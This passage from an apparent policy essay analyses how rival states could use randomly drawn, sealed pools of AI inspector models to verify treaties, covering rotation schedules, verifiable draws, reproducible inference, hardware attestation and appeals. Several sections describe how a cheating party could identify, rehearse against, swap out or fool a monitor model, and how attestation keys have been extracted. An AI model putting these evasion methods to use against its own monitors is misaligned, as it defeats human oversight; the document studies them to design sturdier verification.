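Anyone who disagrees can appeal by putting up a deposit. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes how new validators join the original ones and decide whether to reopen the question. If they do, a new leader proposes an answer and the enlarged group votes on it. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal, until there is a majority or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the deposit.

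The company claims that random selection makes it impossible for attackers to predict or target the validators, and that attacks are much less likely to work on several different models at once. It gives no measurements for either claim. It also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, does better than one voter alone and improves as the group grows. But language models are far from independent. The nine judges discussed earlier were worth about two independent votes. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so appeals could make a wrong answer harder to overturn. If a misleading web page fools 60% of the validators' models, a random group of five will accept it 68% of the time, a group of eleven 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of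 the time.

GenLayer also differs from a sealed pool of inspectors because its draw picks an operator instead of a model. Operators set up their own language models, according to GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles*, so five validators may be running the same one, and an operator could switch models between transactions.

The odds are also unequal. At most 1,000 validators can be active, and a validator's chance of selection rises with the square root of its deposit, where money lent by others counts for less than the validator's own. GenLayer says the square-root rule stops the largest owners from dominating, but an owner can double its chance by splitting its deposit equally among four validators, since each has half the weight of the original. Entering one model in several slots of the pool would similarly raise its odds. GenLayer protects against late entries by counting a new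 deposit only from the second day after its owner makes it.

The appeals would be a useful model for inspections, since the larger group includes the original members. A would appeal reports of a violation. Because B cannot see the records, it would rarely know when to appeal a pass, so the agreement could automatically send a random share of passes to a larger panel.

### How often to change

Changing inspectors more often may add little safety, judging by a result from computer security. Many operating systems place programs at random positions in memory, so that an attacker who wants to hijack one has to guess where its parts are. Some defences, known as moving targets, also change the positions while the program runs. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight found in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that changing the positions after every attempt at most doubles the work for an attacker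 who simply keeps guessing.

An example with eight possible positions shows why. If the position stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs 4.5 guesses on average. If it changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out, so each guess has a one-in-eight chance and the average is eight. With 65,536 positions, the averages are about 32,768 and 65,536. One attack that Evans and colleagues describe broke into a web server with that many positions in an average of 216 seconds, so doubling the time would have added less than four minutes.

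An inspection that let A fail and try again would be much the same. But if the first failure counts, A gets only one guess, and later model changes don't affect its chance of passing the first inspection. They matter afterwards, because conduct that gets past a model once will probably get past it again. The table assumes forty inspections a year and an unchanging violation that six of eight models fail to detect.

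| When the parties draw a new model | Draws per year | Chance of passing all forty inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1 | 75% |
| Every quarter | 4 | 32% |
| Every month | 12 | 3.2% |
| Every inspection | 40 | 0.001% |

Rotation therefore helps far more in inspections than it does against an attacker who guesses. Evans and colleagues also note that changing the target gives no protection against an attack that works on every version. Likewise, rotation doesn't help against conduct that fools every model in the pool.

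They found that changing a secret is more promising against attackers who learn it piece by piece. In their example, the secret is four bytes long and the attacker can confirm one byte at a time, so 1,024 attempts are always enough if the secret stays the same. Changing the secret every 100 attempts lowers the attacker's chance of success within 1,024 attempts to about 1%, and changing it every four attempts lowers it to less than one in ten million. At the slower rate, though, an attacker who makes about 250,000 attempts will probably succeed.

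A party that faces the same inspector for a whole period can similarly learn which model it is facing. Suppose the draw is private but A has copies of all eight models. A can submit a borderline but lawful record that four of them would report and four would pass, and the verdict rules out four models. Two more records, each chosen to split the remaining models evenly, identify the inspector, and A can adjust its conduct to that model for the rest of the period. If the draw is public, A knows the model from the start. When the model changes for every case, A learns from each verdict only about a model that is no longer its inspector.

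Each time the model changes, the parties have to load the new model and confirm that it is the sealed one. The new model has no memory of earlier inspections, although it can reread the old records, which A can no longer alter. An honest company may also find that standards shift from one case to the next. On the other hand, a company whose ordinary logs are flagged as suspicious by one model would fail every inspection if it drew that model for a year. If the model changed every time, the company would fail about five inspections in forty, and everyone could see that the same model was behind all five.

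For a few dozen inspections a year, this overhead is small, and the parties should draw a new model for every case. Continuous monitoring has no separate cases, so changing the model once per period makes more sense there. In that case the draw should be private, and with a pool of eight, the model should change before A has seen three verdicts.

A can also exploit a predictable timetable by waiting until it has identified the model and then doing whatever that model overlooks. The program could make the timing random as well. If there is a one-in-four chance of a new draw each week, a model serves at least four weeks on average, but A never knows whether last week's inspector is still there.

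Evans and colleagues suggest changing on a schedule and also after suspicious events, such as a wrong guess that crashes the program. The equivalent event here is a failed inspection, which should bring in an additional model and leave the first one in place. If a failure replaced the first model, A could fail on purpose over something trivial to get rid of a strict one.

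## Checking afterwards that the draw was fair

After an inspection, each party should be able to confirm on its own that the right model did the work. Most of the checks are arithmetic that a laptop can do in seconds, but showing that the drawn model wrote the report is much harder.

### The checks in order

| Check | Evidence needed | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The parties sealed the pool, and A fixed its records, before the draw | The signed root of the pool and the fingerprint of A's records, with dates that neither side can alter | A second root for the same period, or a fingerprint that appeared after the seed |
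| The seed is genuine | Both commitments, both revealed lines, and the beacon's signature for the round named in advance | A line that does not match its commitment, or a number from another round |
| The rule yields the named model | The rule as a program, the case number, the odds and the list of exclusions | The calculation gives a different model |
| The model is the sealed one | The model's parts and secret values, and the codes that link them to the root | The codes combine to a different root |
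| The report came from that model | Records that let someone repeat the run, or a signed statement from the hardware | The repeated run gives a different report |

The first check depends on dates. B can sign for A's hash on the day it arrives, which is enough to prove the date to the two of them. A third state would have little reason to trust those signatures, because A and B could have backdated them together. To convince it, they would have to publish the hashes where many people keep copies, such as in newspaper notices or on a public blockchain.

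Some checks will fail because of honest mistakes. If A's program writes the case number as "7" and B's writes "07", the hashes will differ and the two programs will probably pick different models. The parties can catch this early by publishing a worked example with an invented seed and confirming that both programs give the same answer.

The agreement also has to settle what happens when a check fails. Otherwise, a party could spoil its own evidence to cancel a result it dislikes. A revealed line that doesn't match its commitment should count as a refusal to reveal. If the wrong model inspected, the parties can run the right one, because A's records have not changed since the draw.

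### A matching hash is not enough

Suppose the draw picks model 3, and A runs it on a computer in its own building because the records are too secret to leave the site. B can hash the file and confirm that it is the sealed model 3. But A could load that file, leave it idle, and have a more lenient model write the report. If B supplies the computer, A has to worry that B is running a harsher model.

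Customers of AI companies have a similar problem, because a company can charge for one model and quietly answer with a cheaper one. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust, But Verify* that proof that a model is running on a machine does not show that the machine uses it to answer requests. Most research on the problem comes from this commercial setting, where the cheat wants to save money on thousands of answers, whereas an inspected party may need to fake only one.

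### Running the inspection again

The most direct check is for someone else to run model 3 on the same records with the same settings. If the second report is identical to A's, then A's report is the one that model 3 gives, whatever A's computer did.

Language models often give different text on a second run, even with settings that should rule out chance. Chips round off every sum, so the order of addition affects the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, its software and how many requests it is processing together. When two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, the tiny differences that result can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there.

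Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia chip. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of the problems got different text on at least two of the chips. Fixing the order of the additions in the main calculations removed the differences in eleven of twelve tests. In the twelfth, one problem (0.08% of the total) still changed because two words were exactly tied on one chip. They found that ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed words, so more precise arithmetic alone would make the changes rare but not eliminate them.

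They also found a source of mismatches unrelated to chips. The standard instructions for one of the models include the current date, and when a set of runs went past midnight, up to 37.6% of problems got different text. Two parties that re-run a March inspection in October could accuse an honest operator for the same reason, so the sealed instructions should contain a fixed date.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, took a different route and left the software alone. Standard software gave results that were identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

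1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights
3. the way the work is split among several chips
4. the versions of the software
5. the number of requests processed together at each step.

The first four rarely change during an inspection, and the fifth adds one whole number per step to the record. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It reproduced the internal results of a small model exactly. A state that cannot buy its rival's chips could use such a program to check the rival's work. The program does not yet handle other makers' chips or the "mixture-of-experts" design that most leading models use.

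Estimates of how much reproducible output slows a machine vary widely. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first widely discussed method cut the amount of text a machine could produce by about 61.5%, and a later version cut it by about 34%. *IsoMoE* (2026) gives losses of up to 52% for another system, while the company behind EigenAI, a service for checkable AI output, reports losses of 2–5% for its main calculations. Cankaya's method adds almost no overhead for the operator. These differences matter to a company with millions of customers, but forty treaty inspections a year could easily be run at half speed.

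Models often choose their words partly at random, so an operator who can repeat the run could do so until it produced a favourable report. The random numbers used to choose the words should therefore come from the same seed as the draw, hashed with a different label, so that each inspection has only one valid report.

### Who may re-run it

B cannot take A's secret records home to repeat the inspection. Instead, each side could put a computer in A's building, and both computers would run model 3. A simple device that both sides have examined would release the report only if the computers agreed on every bit. If they disagreed, the device would release only that fact. B's staff would guard B's computer during the run, and A would keep it and destroy it afterwards so that it could not carry secrets out. Either side could cause a disagreement on purpose, so the parties would also need a spare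 computer, chosen at random from several identical ones.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that re-runs work only when someone disputes it. The operator signs a receipt with the hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes the encrypted request and answer. During a set period, anyone can ask for a check. A random committee then decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs the model again and compares the results byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get the operator's answer, the operator loses a deposit.

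In 10,000 runs of the system on one type of Nvidia chip, the H100, every result matched. No results matched between the H100 and the older A100, so the operator and the committee have to use the same type of chip. Rival states would also have to accept the assumption that at least two thirds of the committee, measured by money deposited, is honest, which is much harder for them than for a company.

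Re-running a random sample of records works well against an operator who falsifies many of them. If a share p of the records is false and a checker re-runs k records chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 re-runs would catch an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand about 96% of the time. But a party that fakes one inspection out of forty has only a 25% chance of being caught if the other side re-runs ten. With so few inspections, the parties should re-run all of them.

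### Hardware that signs for its software

Some processors can confirm what software they are running, which is called attestation. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the one it expected. The processor also encrypts the program's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how current Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips extend this protection to the whole path between them.

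For an inspection, the hash would have to cover everything from reading A's records to signing the report. Otherwise A could attest that model 3 is loaded and still use another model, as Yuan and colleagues warn. If this is done properly, B can check the run without repeating it or seeing the records.

It also reduces a model's output only slightly when configured well. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works on this technology, found that running a model this way reduced its output by about 1–3% with good settings and 30–40% with careless ones. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on an older Nvidia chip. These figures don't show whether the protection holds.

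There is good reason to doubt that it would hold in A's own building. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University read the traffic between Intel processors and their memory and extracted the signing keys, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then run work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. An inspected state could carry out such an attack, because it would have its own engineers and unlimited time alone with the machine.

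An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the root signing key from the first generation of AMD's protected server processors using software alone. The method also depends on the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to trust that the United States had not obtained their keys. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. The signed statement is useful as a second line of evidence, but hostile states should not base an agreement on it.

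In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its inputs, could replace both the second run and the trusted chip. For now, producing one is far too slow. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate from published speeds that proving an answer of 2,000 word pieces from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after about 23 days of preparation. Proving the work of an inspector that reads a million lines of code would take far longer.

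### Judging the text

Even if nobody can match the original equipment exactly, a checker can test whether the report looks like the drawn model's work. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the calculation with the same random numbers on whatever chips the checker has, and more than 98% of the word-pieces come out the same. Where they differ, the method measures how far the reported piece scored below the checker's own choice. Many large gaps suggest a different model, since a small rounding error produces a small gap.

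With this method, 300 word-pieces were enough to detect almost perfectly when an operator used a heavily compressed copy of the model. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand. A slight increase in the randomness of the wording was hard to detect in one larger model when honest operators used different chips.

This works for judging a whole report but is less reassuring for the verdict. If model 3 gave nearly equal probabilities to "compliant" and "violation", either answer would pass the check, because rounding differences could explain it. The parties could treat a close verdict as a reason for a second inspection.

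Other methods, such as *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), need no shared random numbers. *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers and counts the answers that are still too surprising. Checking 200 answers costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one AI chip. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of 26 apparently honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials.

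In one trial, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long answers, the method caught the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. This is worrying because a party that wanted to replace a strict inspector would also choose a closely related model, such as a copy of model 3 that it had trained slightly to overlook one kind of violation.

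Asking the machine test questions is weaker still. Yuan and colleagues could easily tell Meta's Llama from Google's Gemma by repeating 20 factual questions, because any two of their three models differed by at least 32 times the largest variation within one. But according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a compressed model scores about the same as the original on standard tests, and using it for only a random share of questions hides it further. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that an operator who recognises the test questions can send only those to the right model.

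| Method | Cost | Errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | One more run, plus up to 60% slower output if the software has to change | None if the settings match | Someone must hold the model, the records and the settings |
| Attestation | About 1–8% slower | No measured rate | Stolen keys, and trust in the manufacturer |
| Re-run with the same random numbers | One more pass over the text | Needs hundreds to thousands of word-pieces | Close verdicts and small changes |
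| Text alone | Under 16 cents for 200 answers | Up to 6.9% false alarms | Close relatives of the drawn model |

For two rival states, the exact re-run on two machines is the best of these methods, supplemented by attestation. The statistical methods suit companies that want to check a supplier over many answers.

### When there are no records

Suppose B drew the models privately, kept no seeds, and published only the list of which model inspected whom. A notices that model 6 did 12 of its 40 inspections, instead of the expected five. A given model would come up 12 or more times by chance only about 0.27% of the time.

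This is weaker evidence than it seems, because A would have complained about any of the eight models, and the chance that at least one of them comes up so often is about 2.2%. If twenty parties each watch their own lists, the chance that at least one sees a count this high is about 36%. To keep the chance of any false accusation in a year below 1%, the parties would have to ignore any model that did fewer than 15 of 40 inspections.

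A test that strict catches very little. If B secretly doubles model 6's chance of being drawn for A, from one in eight to one in four, model 6 will reach 15 inspections in only about 5% of years. If B steers only the draw for the inspection it cares about most, nothing in the list will look odd.

A can use the seed and the rule to recompute each draw separately. One wrong result out of forty exposes B, and an honest B passes all the checks, however many parties run them.

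### Two audits that looked like lightning

A dispute over tax audits shows how little we can learn from the odds about whether a draw was fair. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had picked both James Comey and Andrew McCabe for rare, intensive audits. President Trump had dismissed Comey as FBI director in 2017, and McCabe had been Comey's deputy. The IRS is supposed to choose people for these audits at random, and each person's odds of being picked were between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 30,000.

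The relevant chance is that the draw picks at least two of Trump's prominent critics, because any two would have raised the same suspicion. Multiplying the two odds gives only the chance of picking these particular two, which is less than one in 400 million. At odds of 1 in 25,000 a year over three years of audits, the chance of picking at least two is about 1 in 14,000 if there were 100 such critics, and about 1 in 150 if there were 1,000. Nobody can say how many critics to count, so the calculation cannot show whether someone interfered.

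The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed the selection and reported in late 2022 that it had been random. That may well be right, but the public has to trust the reviewer because outsiders cannot repeat the draw.

In *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, published in Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla designs a draw that taxpayers could repeat. In the simplest version, the IRS publishes a numbered list of taxpayers and a selection program, then takes a seed from a source that nobody can control. This version would reveal private information, so Rescorla hides the names in stages.

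Hashing each name with its social security number doesn't hide the entry, because an attacker can try all billion possible numbers. Adding a fresh secret to each entry prevents this guessing but lets the IRS stuff the list with copies of one name, as a nominator can stuff a pool. Rescorla therefore uses a verifiable random function, which allows only one code per name. Everyone can check that the program picked the right codes, and each person picked gets a proof that one of those codes is theirs. If the IRS wants to audit richer people more often, it can give them extra entries, numbered so that nobody can have more than the rules allow.

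Rescorla admits that the design stops the IRS from singling someone out but not from protecting someone, because the agency can leave a person off the list. Anyone would have noticed a missing name when the names were public, but nobody can spot a missing code among millions. The agency could also pick someone fairly and then not audit them. Rescorla knows of no simple fix and suggests internal checks.

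### Judges in Poland and inspectors in China

Since 2018, a computer system run by Poland's Ministry of Justice has assigned court cases to judges at random. The minister at the time was also the country's chief prosecutor, so critics wanted to know how the system chose judges. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm, and campaigners sued. After several years, the highest administrative court held that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published a description of it.

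This was an improvement, but it covers only one item on the checklist. A litigant who knows the rule still needs the seed and the other inputs, such as which judges were available that day and how heavy their workloads were. The seed must also come from a source the ministry does not control, or an official could keep drawing until a judge they liked came up.

China has applied random selection on a much larger scale. In 2015 its central government told regulators to adopt "double random" inspections. An agency keeps one list of businesses and one of inspectors, draws from both at random, and makes the findings public. Choosing both at random makes it harder for an inspector to build a comfortable relationship with a company or to keep returning to one for bribes. Agencies must also keep an electronic record of each step so that officials can trace who was responsible.

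The trail is useful mainly to the agency's own superiors. A company that receives three visits in a year can read the published findings, but to rule out a grudge it would need both lists, the seed, and the rule, all fixed in advance. It can't judge from the number of visits either, because agencies may inspect businesses with poor records more often, and a company that doesn't know its odds of inspection can't tell whether three visits are too many.

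Two states could use the same idea to draw both the inspector model and the place it inspects. If A has ten data centres and the pool has eight models, hashing one seed with two different labels picks one of 80 combinations, and A has to prepare for all of them. Both sides sign the list of models, so neither can leave one out without the other knowing. But A alone supplies the list of data centres, and Rescorla's gap reappears because no draw can pick a site that A has not declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what a state has declared, and suggest intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, among other methods.

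## How much transparency this gives back

The checks in the last section establish that the agreed model did the inspection. If the parties had instead used a single model that everyone could study and run, the inspected party would know a good deal more. Hiding the inspector, or changing it, takes some of that knowledge away. An inspected party, A, may want five different things:

1. to know the rules
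2. to foresee how an inspector will judge its conduct
3. to know that nobody chose the inspector against it
4. to get the same treatment as others who did the same
5. to be able to contest a verdict.

If everyone holds a single agreed model, A gets nearly all of this transparency, but a cheat can rehearse against the model without limit. If the rival party B freely picks a hidden model, A gets none of it. A verifiable draw restores some parts of this transparency almost completely and others hardly at all.

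### What a sealed procedure can prove

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people can hold a decision system to account without seeing all of it. The paper discusses software that makes official or commercial decisions, such as which tax returns to audit. Publishing everything about such software could expose private data and teach cheats what to avoid. The paper instead proposes that operators prove "procedural regularity", which means that they fixed the rule before they knew whom it would affect and applied the same rule to everyone. It also means that anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and that no interested party controlled the random numbers.

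Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 residence permits a year. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and this can put winners in danger, because others may take a win as proof of secret work for the United States. Publishing the program would not settle the matter. It seems to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so it would pick different winners on every run. Publishing the applications would expose the applicants. Kroll and colleagues propose the following instead:

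1. The State Department publishes a commitment to the lottery program long before the draw.
2. It publishes a commitment to the applications.
3. It takes a seed from a source it cannot control, such as a public ceremony.
4. It publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, gives those results.
5. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the department to open the commitments.

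Rotation among inspectors follows the same plan except in the fourth step, with the sealed pool in place of the program and A's fingerprinted records in place of the applications. A zero-knowledge proof for a large language model would take weeks, so in that step the parties have to run the model again.

A fair procedure can still apply a bad rule. Suppose all eight models are instructed to report any gap of more than an hour in the logs. A company that shuts its machines down every night for maintenance will fail every inspection, even though every hash, signature and seed is correct. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that proving software meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or socially acceptable. Procedural transparency lets A see that the others followed the agreed procedure, but A also needs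 substantive transparency to see what the rule is and judge it.

Commitments can help a little with the second kind. Each part of a model has its own seal, so the parties can open the instructions and keep the weights secret, and A would then find the line about gaps. They can also test a sealed model for particular faults. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. For an inspection, the parties could run the drawn model on A's records twice, with A's name changed to B's the second time, and publish only whether the verdict changed. That would expose a model trained to be harsh on A by name, but it would miss one that recognises A by how A keeps its logs.

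### Want by want

A learns nothing about the rules from the draw. With any kind of pool, A has the text of the agreement but doesn't know how the models interpret it. Even a copy of a model helps only partly because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code of a machine-learning system shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. With an open pool, A can try cases on the models, but it cannot work out their rule by reading the weights.

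Some of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the agreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) deals with rating tasks that have more than one right answer, because the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. If an agreement bans training AI "for military use", eight competent models might split four to four on whether the ban covers a program that schedules lorries for an army. No way of choosing inspectors will fix that, so the parties have to rewrite the rule.

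The scheme deliberately keeps a party from predicting the inspector's verdict, because a copy of the inspector that let an honest party check its ordinary logs would also let a cheat rehearse. If the pool is open, A can still work out its odds by running all eight models and learning that, say, seven would pass its records. If the pool is sealed, A can't do this, but the parties could allow a limited number of rehearsals. For example, a neutral body could run one sealed model on A's draft records twice a year and tell A the verdicts. With two rehearsals and one final attempt, a cheat whose doctored versions each had a one in ten chance of passing would succeed about 27% of the time, compared with 96% after thirty rehearsals. Even two rehearsals weaken the inspection, so the parties might prefer to publish sample records that every model in the pool passes.

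A verifiable draw helps most with the third want. Once A has recomputed the draw, it knows that B did not pick model 6 for being harsh on A. But A still doesn't know whether B kept such models out of the pool. If B filled the pool with eight models it likes, even a random draw gives B an inspector it likes.

For the fourth want, the draw gives every party the same odds but does not guarantee the same verdict. A also needs to see more than its own draws. Kroll and colleagues note that people who audit only their own decisions will not catch a departure from the rule that favours somebody else. If B quietly gives an ally a lenient inspector, the ally has no reason to complain. The agreement should therefore require that the evidence for every party's draws be published, which is possible without showing anyone's records.

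The fifth want depends on A having something definite to dispute. With a hidden inspector, A can only protest, but after a verifiable draw it can point to a particular model, a fixed set of records and a run that others can repeat. A still can't dispute the inspector's reasons, because it receives only a one-bit verdict. The inspector could write out its reasons for A alone. They would contain A's secrets, but A already knows those, and B would still receive only the verdict. The drawback is that A learns how that model reaches its verdicts, which helps A tune against it if the model stays in the pool.

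### Verdicts that depend on luck

Suppose two companies keep identical logs. One draws inspector model 6 and fails, and the other draws model 2 and passes. Both draws were fair, but the first company will still feel cheated.

Human courts have the same problem. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) studied asylum decisions in the United States. Clerks in each immigration court assign nearly all cases to judges at random, so judges in the same court should see similar cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of 426 Colombians, and another to 88% of 334. In San Francisco, judges' grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 84%. For all applicants from countries whose people often win asylum, about a third of the judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami had grant rates more than 50% above or below their own court's average.

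Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* shows that if judges receive cases at random, the gap between two judges' acceptance rates is the smallest share of cases they would decide differently. For the two Miami judges, that gap is 83%. They would disagree on exactly 83% of cases if the strict judge accepted only people the lenient one would also have accepted, and on 93% if they never accepted the same person.

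Later studies found similar results. In *Asylum* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed 595,795 applications and allowed for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependents. It estimated that a typical applicant's chance of asylum would vary by 47 percentage points depending on the judge, or by 57 points if the applicant first made the claim in court. GAO could not allow for the merits of each case, because the courts' database does not record them. TRAC (2025), a research project that publishes data on the immigration courts, found judges in San Francisco with grant rates of 97.1% and 4.8% over the six years to August 2025.

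None of this shows which judges were wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues stress that a judge far from the average may be the one who decides fairly. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who get every case wrong in the same way. Adding a third judge who gets every case right makes the court less consistent but more accurate. Likewise, if only one model reports a violation, the others may have missed it.

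Parties to an inspection agreement can measure how much a verdict depends on the draw better than a court can, because eight models can all read the same records. Two judges never decide the same case in isolation, so Fischman can only set limits on how often they would disagree. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. If one of the eight models reports a violation and seven don't, two models drawn at random would disagree 25% of the time, since 7 of the 28 pairs differ. The parties could publish the average disagreement rate over their test records, so that everyone knew beforehand how much the draw matters.

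Even with a single model, the verdict depends partly on chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) examines how consistently AI judges rate the same text across repeated runs with the same settings. Fixing the random numbers makes a verdict repeatable, but the verdict is still a matter of chance if other numbers would have reversed it. Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces the role of chance.

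A sealed pool avoids a problem that asylum courts have had recently. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of the number who had been serving. Judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. New appointments are only part of the reason. Of the 130 judges who served throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. TRAC notes that the kinds of cases and current policy also affect these rates. Random assignment within a court doesn't protect applicants when the government can replace the judges or the judges change their standards. Sealing the pool prevents both until the parties agree on a new one.

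### One judge for everyone

The simplest way to remove luck is to use a single model for everyone, so that identical logs get identical verdicts. But some people oppose drastic responses to unequal outcomes. The *Stanford Law Review* asked the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky to consider the policy implications of *Refugee Roulette*, and he advised against such responses, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

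Another argument is that a single judge is worse than many. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary treatment by an algorithm is not a moral concern in itself, except in special circumstances. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has not necessarily wronged that person, who can apply elsewhere. But as they observed in an earlier abstract, *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), one automated system can replace thousands of people who each had their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. If every employer uses that system, they will all reject the same person for the same silly reason.

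The same could happen to an honest company whose logs the one approved inspector misreads. It would fail the treaty inspection, and then its insurer's and customers' checks if they used the same model. If one model in eight misreads the company's logs and there are forty inspections a year, one permanently chosen model would fail it every time or never, while a fresh draw for each inspection would fail it about five times. The average is the same, but rotation replaces a 12.5% risk of failing every inspection with a 99.5% chance of at least one false report in the year.

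The better system for this company depends on what a report leads to. If one report brings sanctions, rotation is worse. If a report only starts a closer look, rotation is better, because five closer looks are a nuisance, while forty failures in a row would make the company look guilty. The argument for rotation therefore assumes that no single verdict does much damage.

Creel and Hellman extend their worry to different algorithms that rely on the same data, so it applies directly to a pool of language models. The shared errors that help a cheat get past the whole pool also hurt some honest parties. An honest party whose records resembled the items that all nine of Kohli's AI judges got wrong would fail whichever model was drawn.

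### Differences worth keeping

Rotation needs inspectors that differ, but some differences make results depend on luck without adding any protection. For example, rotating among models that differ only in their reporting threshold protects no better than always using the strictest one. If one model reports any record that scores above 60 out of 100 for suspicion and another reports only those above 80, an honest company whose record scores 70 passes or fails depending on which model is drawn.

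The parties can remove this luck by agreeing on one threshold. If they set it at 60, they lose no protection, but the company with a score of 70 now fails every time. Because this failure is predictable, the company can ask for a higher threshold before the agreement starts. If they set it at 80, the company always passes, but so does a cheat who scores 70.

Differences in the models' blind spots protect against cheating because a cheat has to guess which model will be selected. The same differences mean that two models will sometimes disagree about an honest party, and the parties cannot remove that disagreement without also removing the protection.

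The parties could make the inspector models equally strict on average by setting each model's threshold so that it wrongly reports, say, 1% of a set of honest test records. The models may still wrongly report different honest records. Requiring every model to report the same share of cases would be simpler, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected such quotas for asylum judges. They argued that the average grant rate may itself be wrong, nobody can say how much variation around it is acceptable, and a quota would lag behind changes in the world. Inspectors are easier to calibrate than judges because testers can write records they know to be honest.

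### Appeals

Even with good thresholds, some honest parties will draw the one model that misreads them. The parties could let a report stand only if a second model, drawn at random from the rest, agrees. Or A could appeal to the whole pool, and the report would stand only if an agreed number of the eight models upheld it. The table shows the chance that a report is made and survives a challenge.

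| Models that would report the records | No appeal | A second drawn model must agree | At least two of all eight must report | At least five of all eight must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 4% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 54% | 75% | 75% |

All three kinds of challenge protect the honest party in the first row, but each weakens the draw in a different way. If a second model is drawn, A cannot predict which of the 28 pairs will judge it, but A needs to fool only one of the two. Conduct that fools half the pool is caught 21% of the time instead of 50%.

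A vote of the whole pool takes chance out of the final result. If the pool is open, a cheat can work out that result in advance, as it could with a fixed panel, and the draw decides only whether the vote happens. Under a majority rule, the cheat needs to fool only four models. Requiring just one other model to agree is much better, because the vote then changes nothing for a cheat that has fooled six or fewer.

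An appeal greatly helps a cheat that has fooled exactly seven models, raising its chance of getting through forty inspections from about 0.5% to 100%. No voting rule can separate this cheat from the honest party in the first row, since each has one report against it and seven passes. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, discusses a standard for trials based on whether there was a reasonable probability of a different result. Both the honest party and the cheat could say that any other model in the pool would have cleared them.

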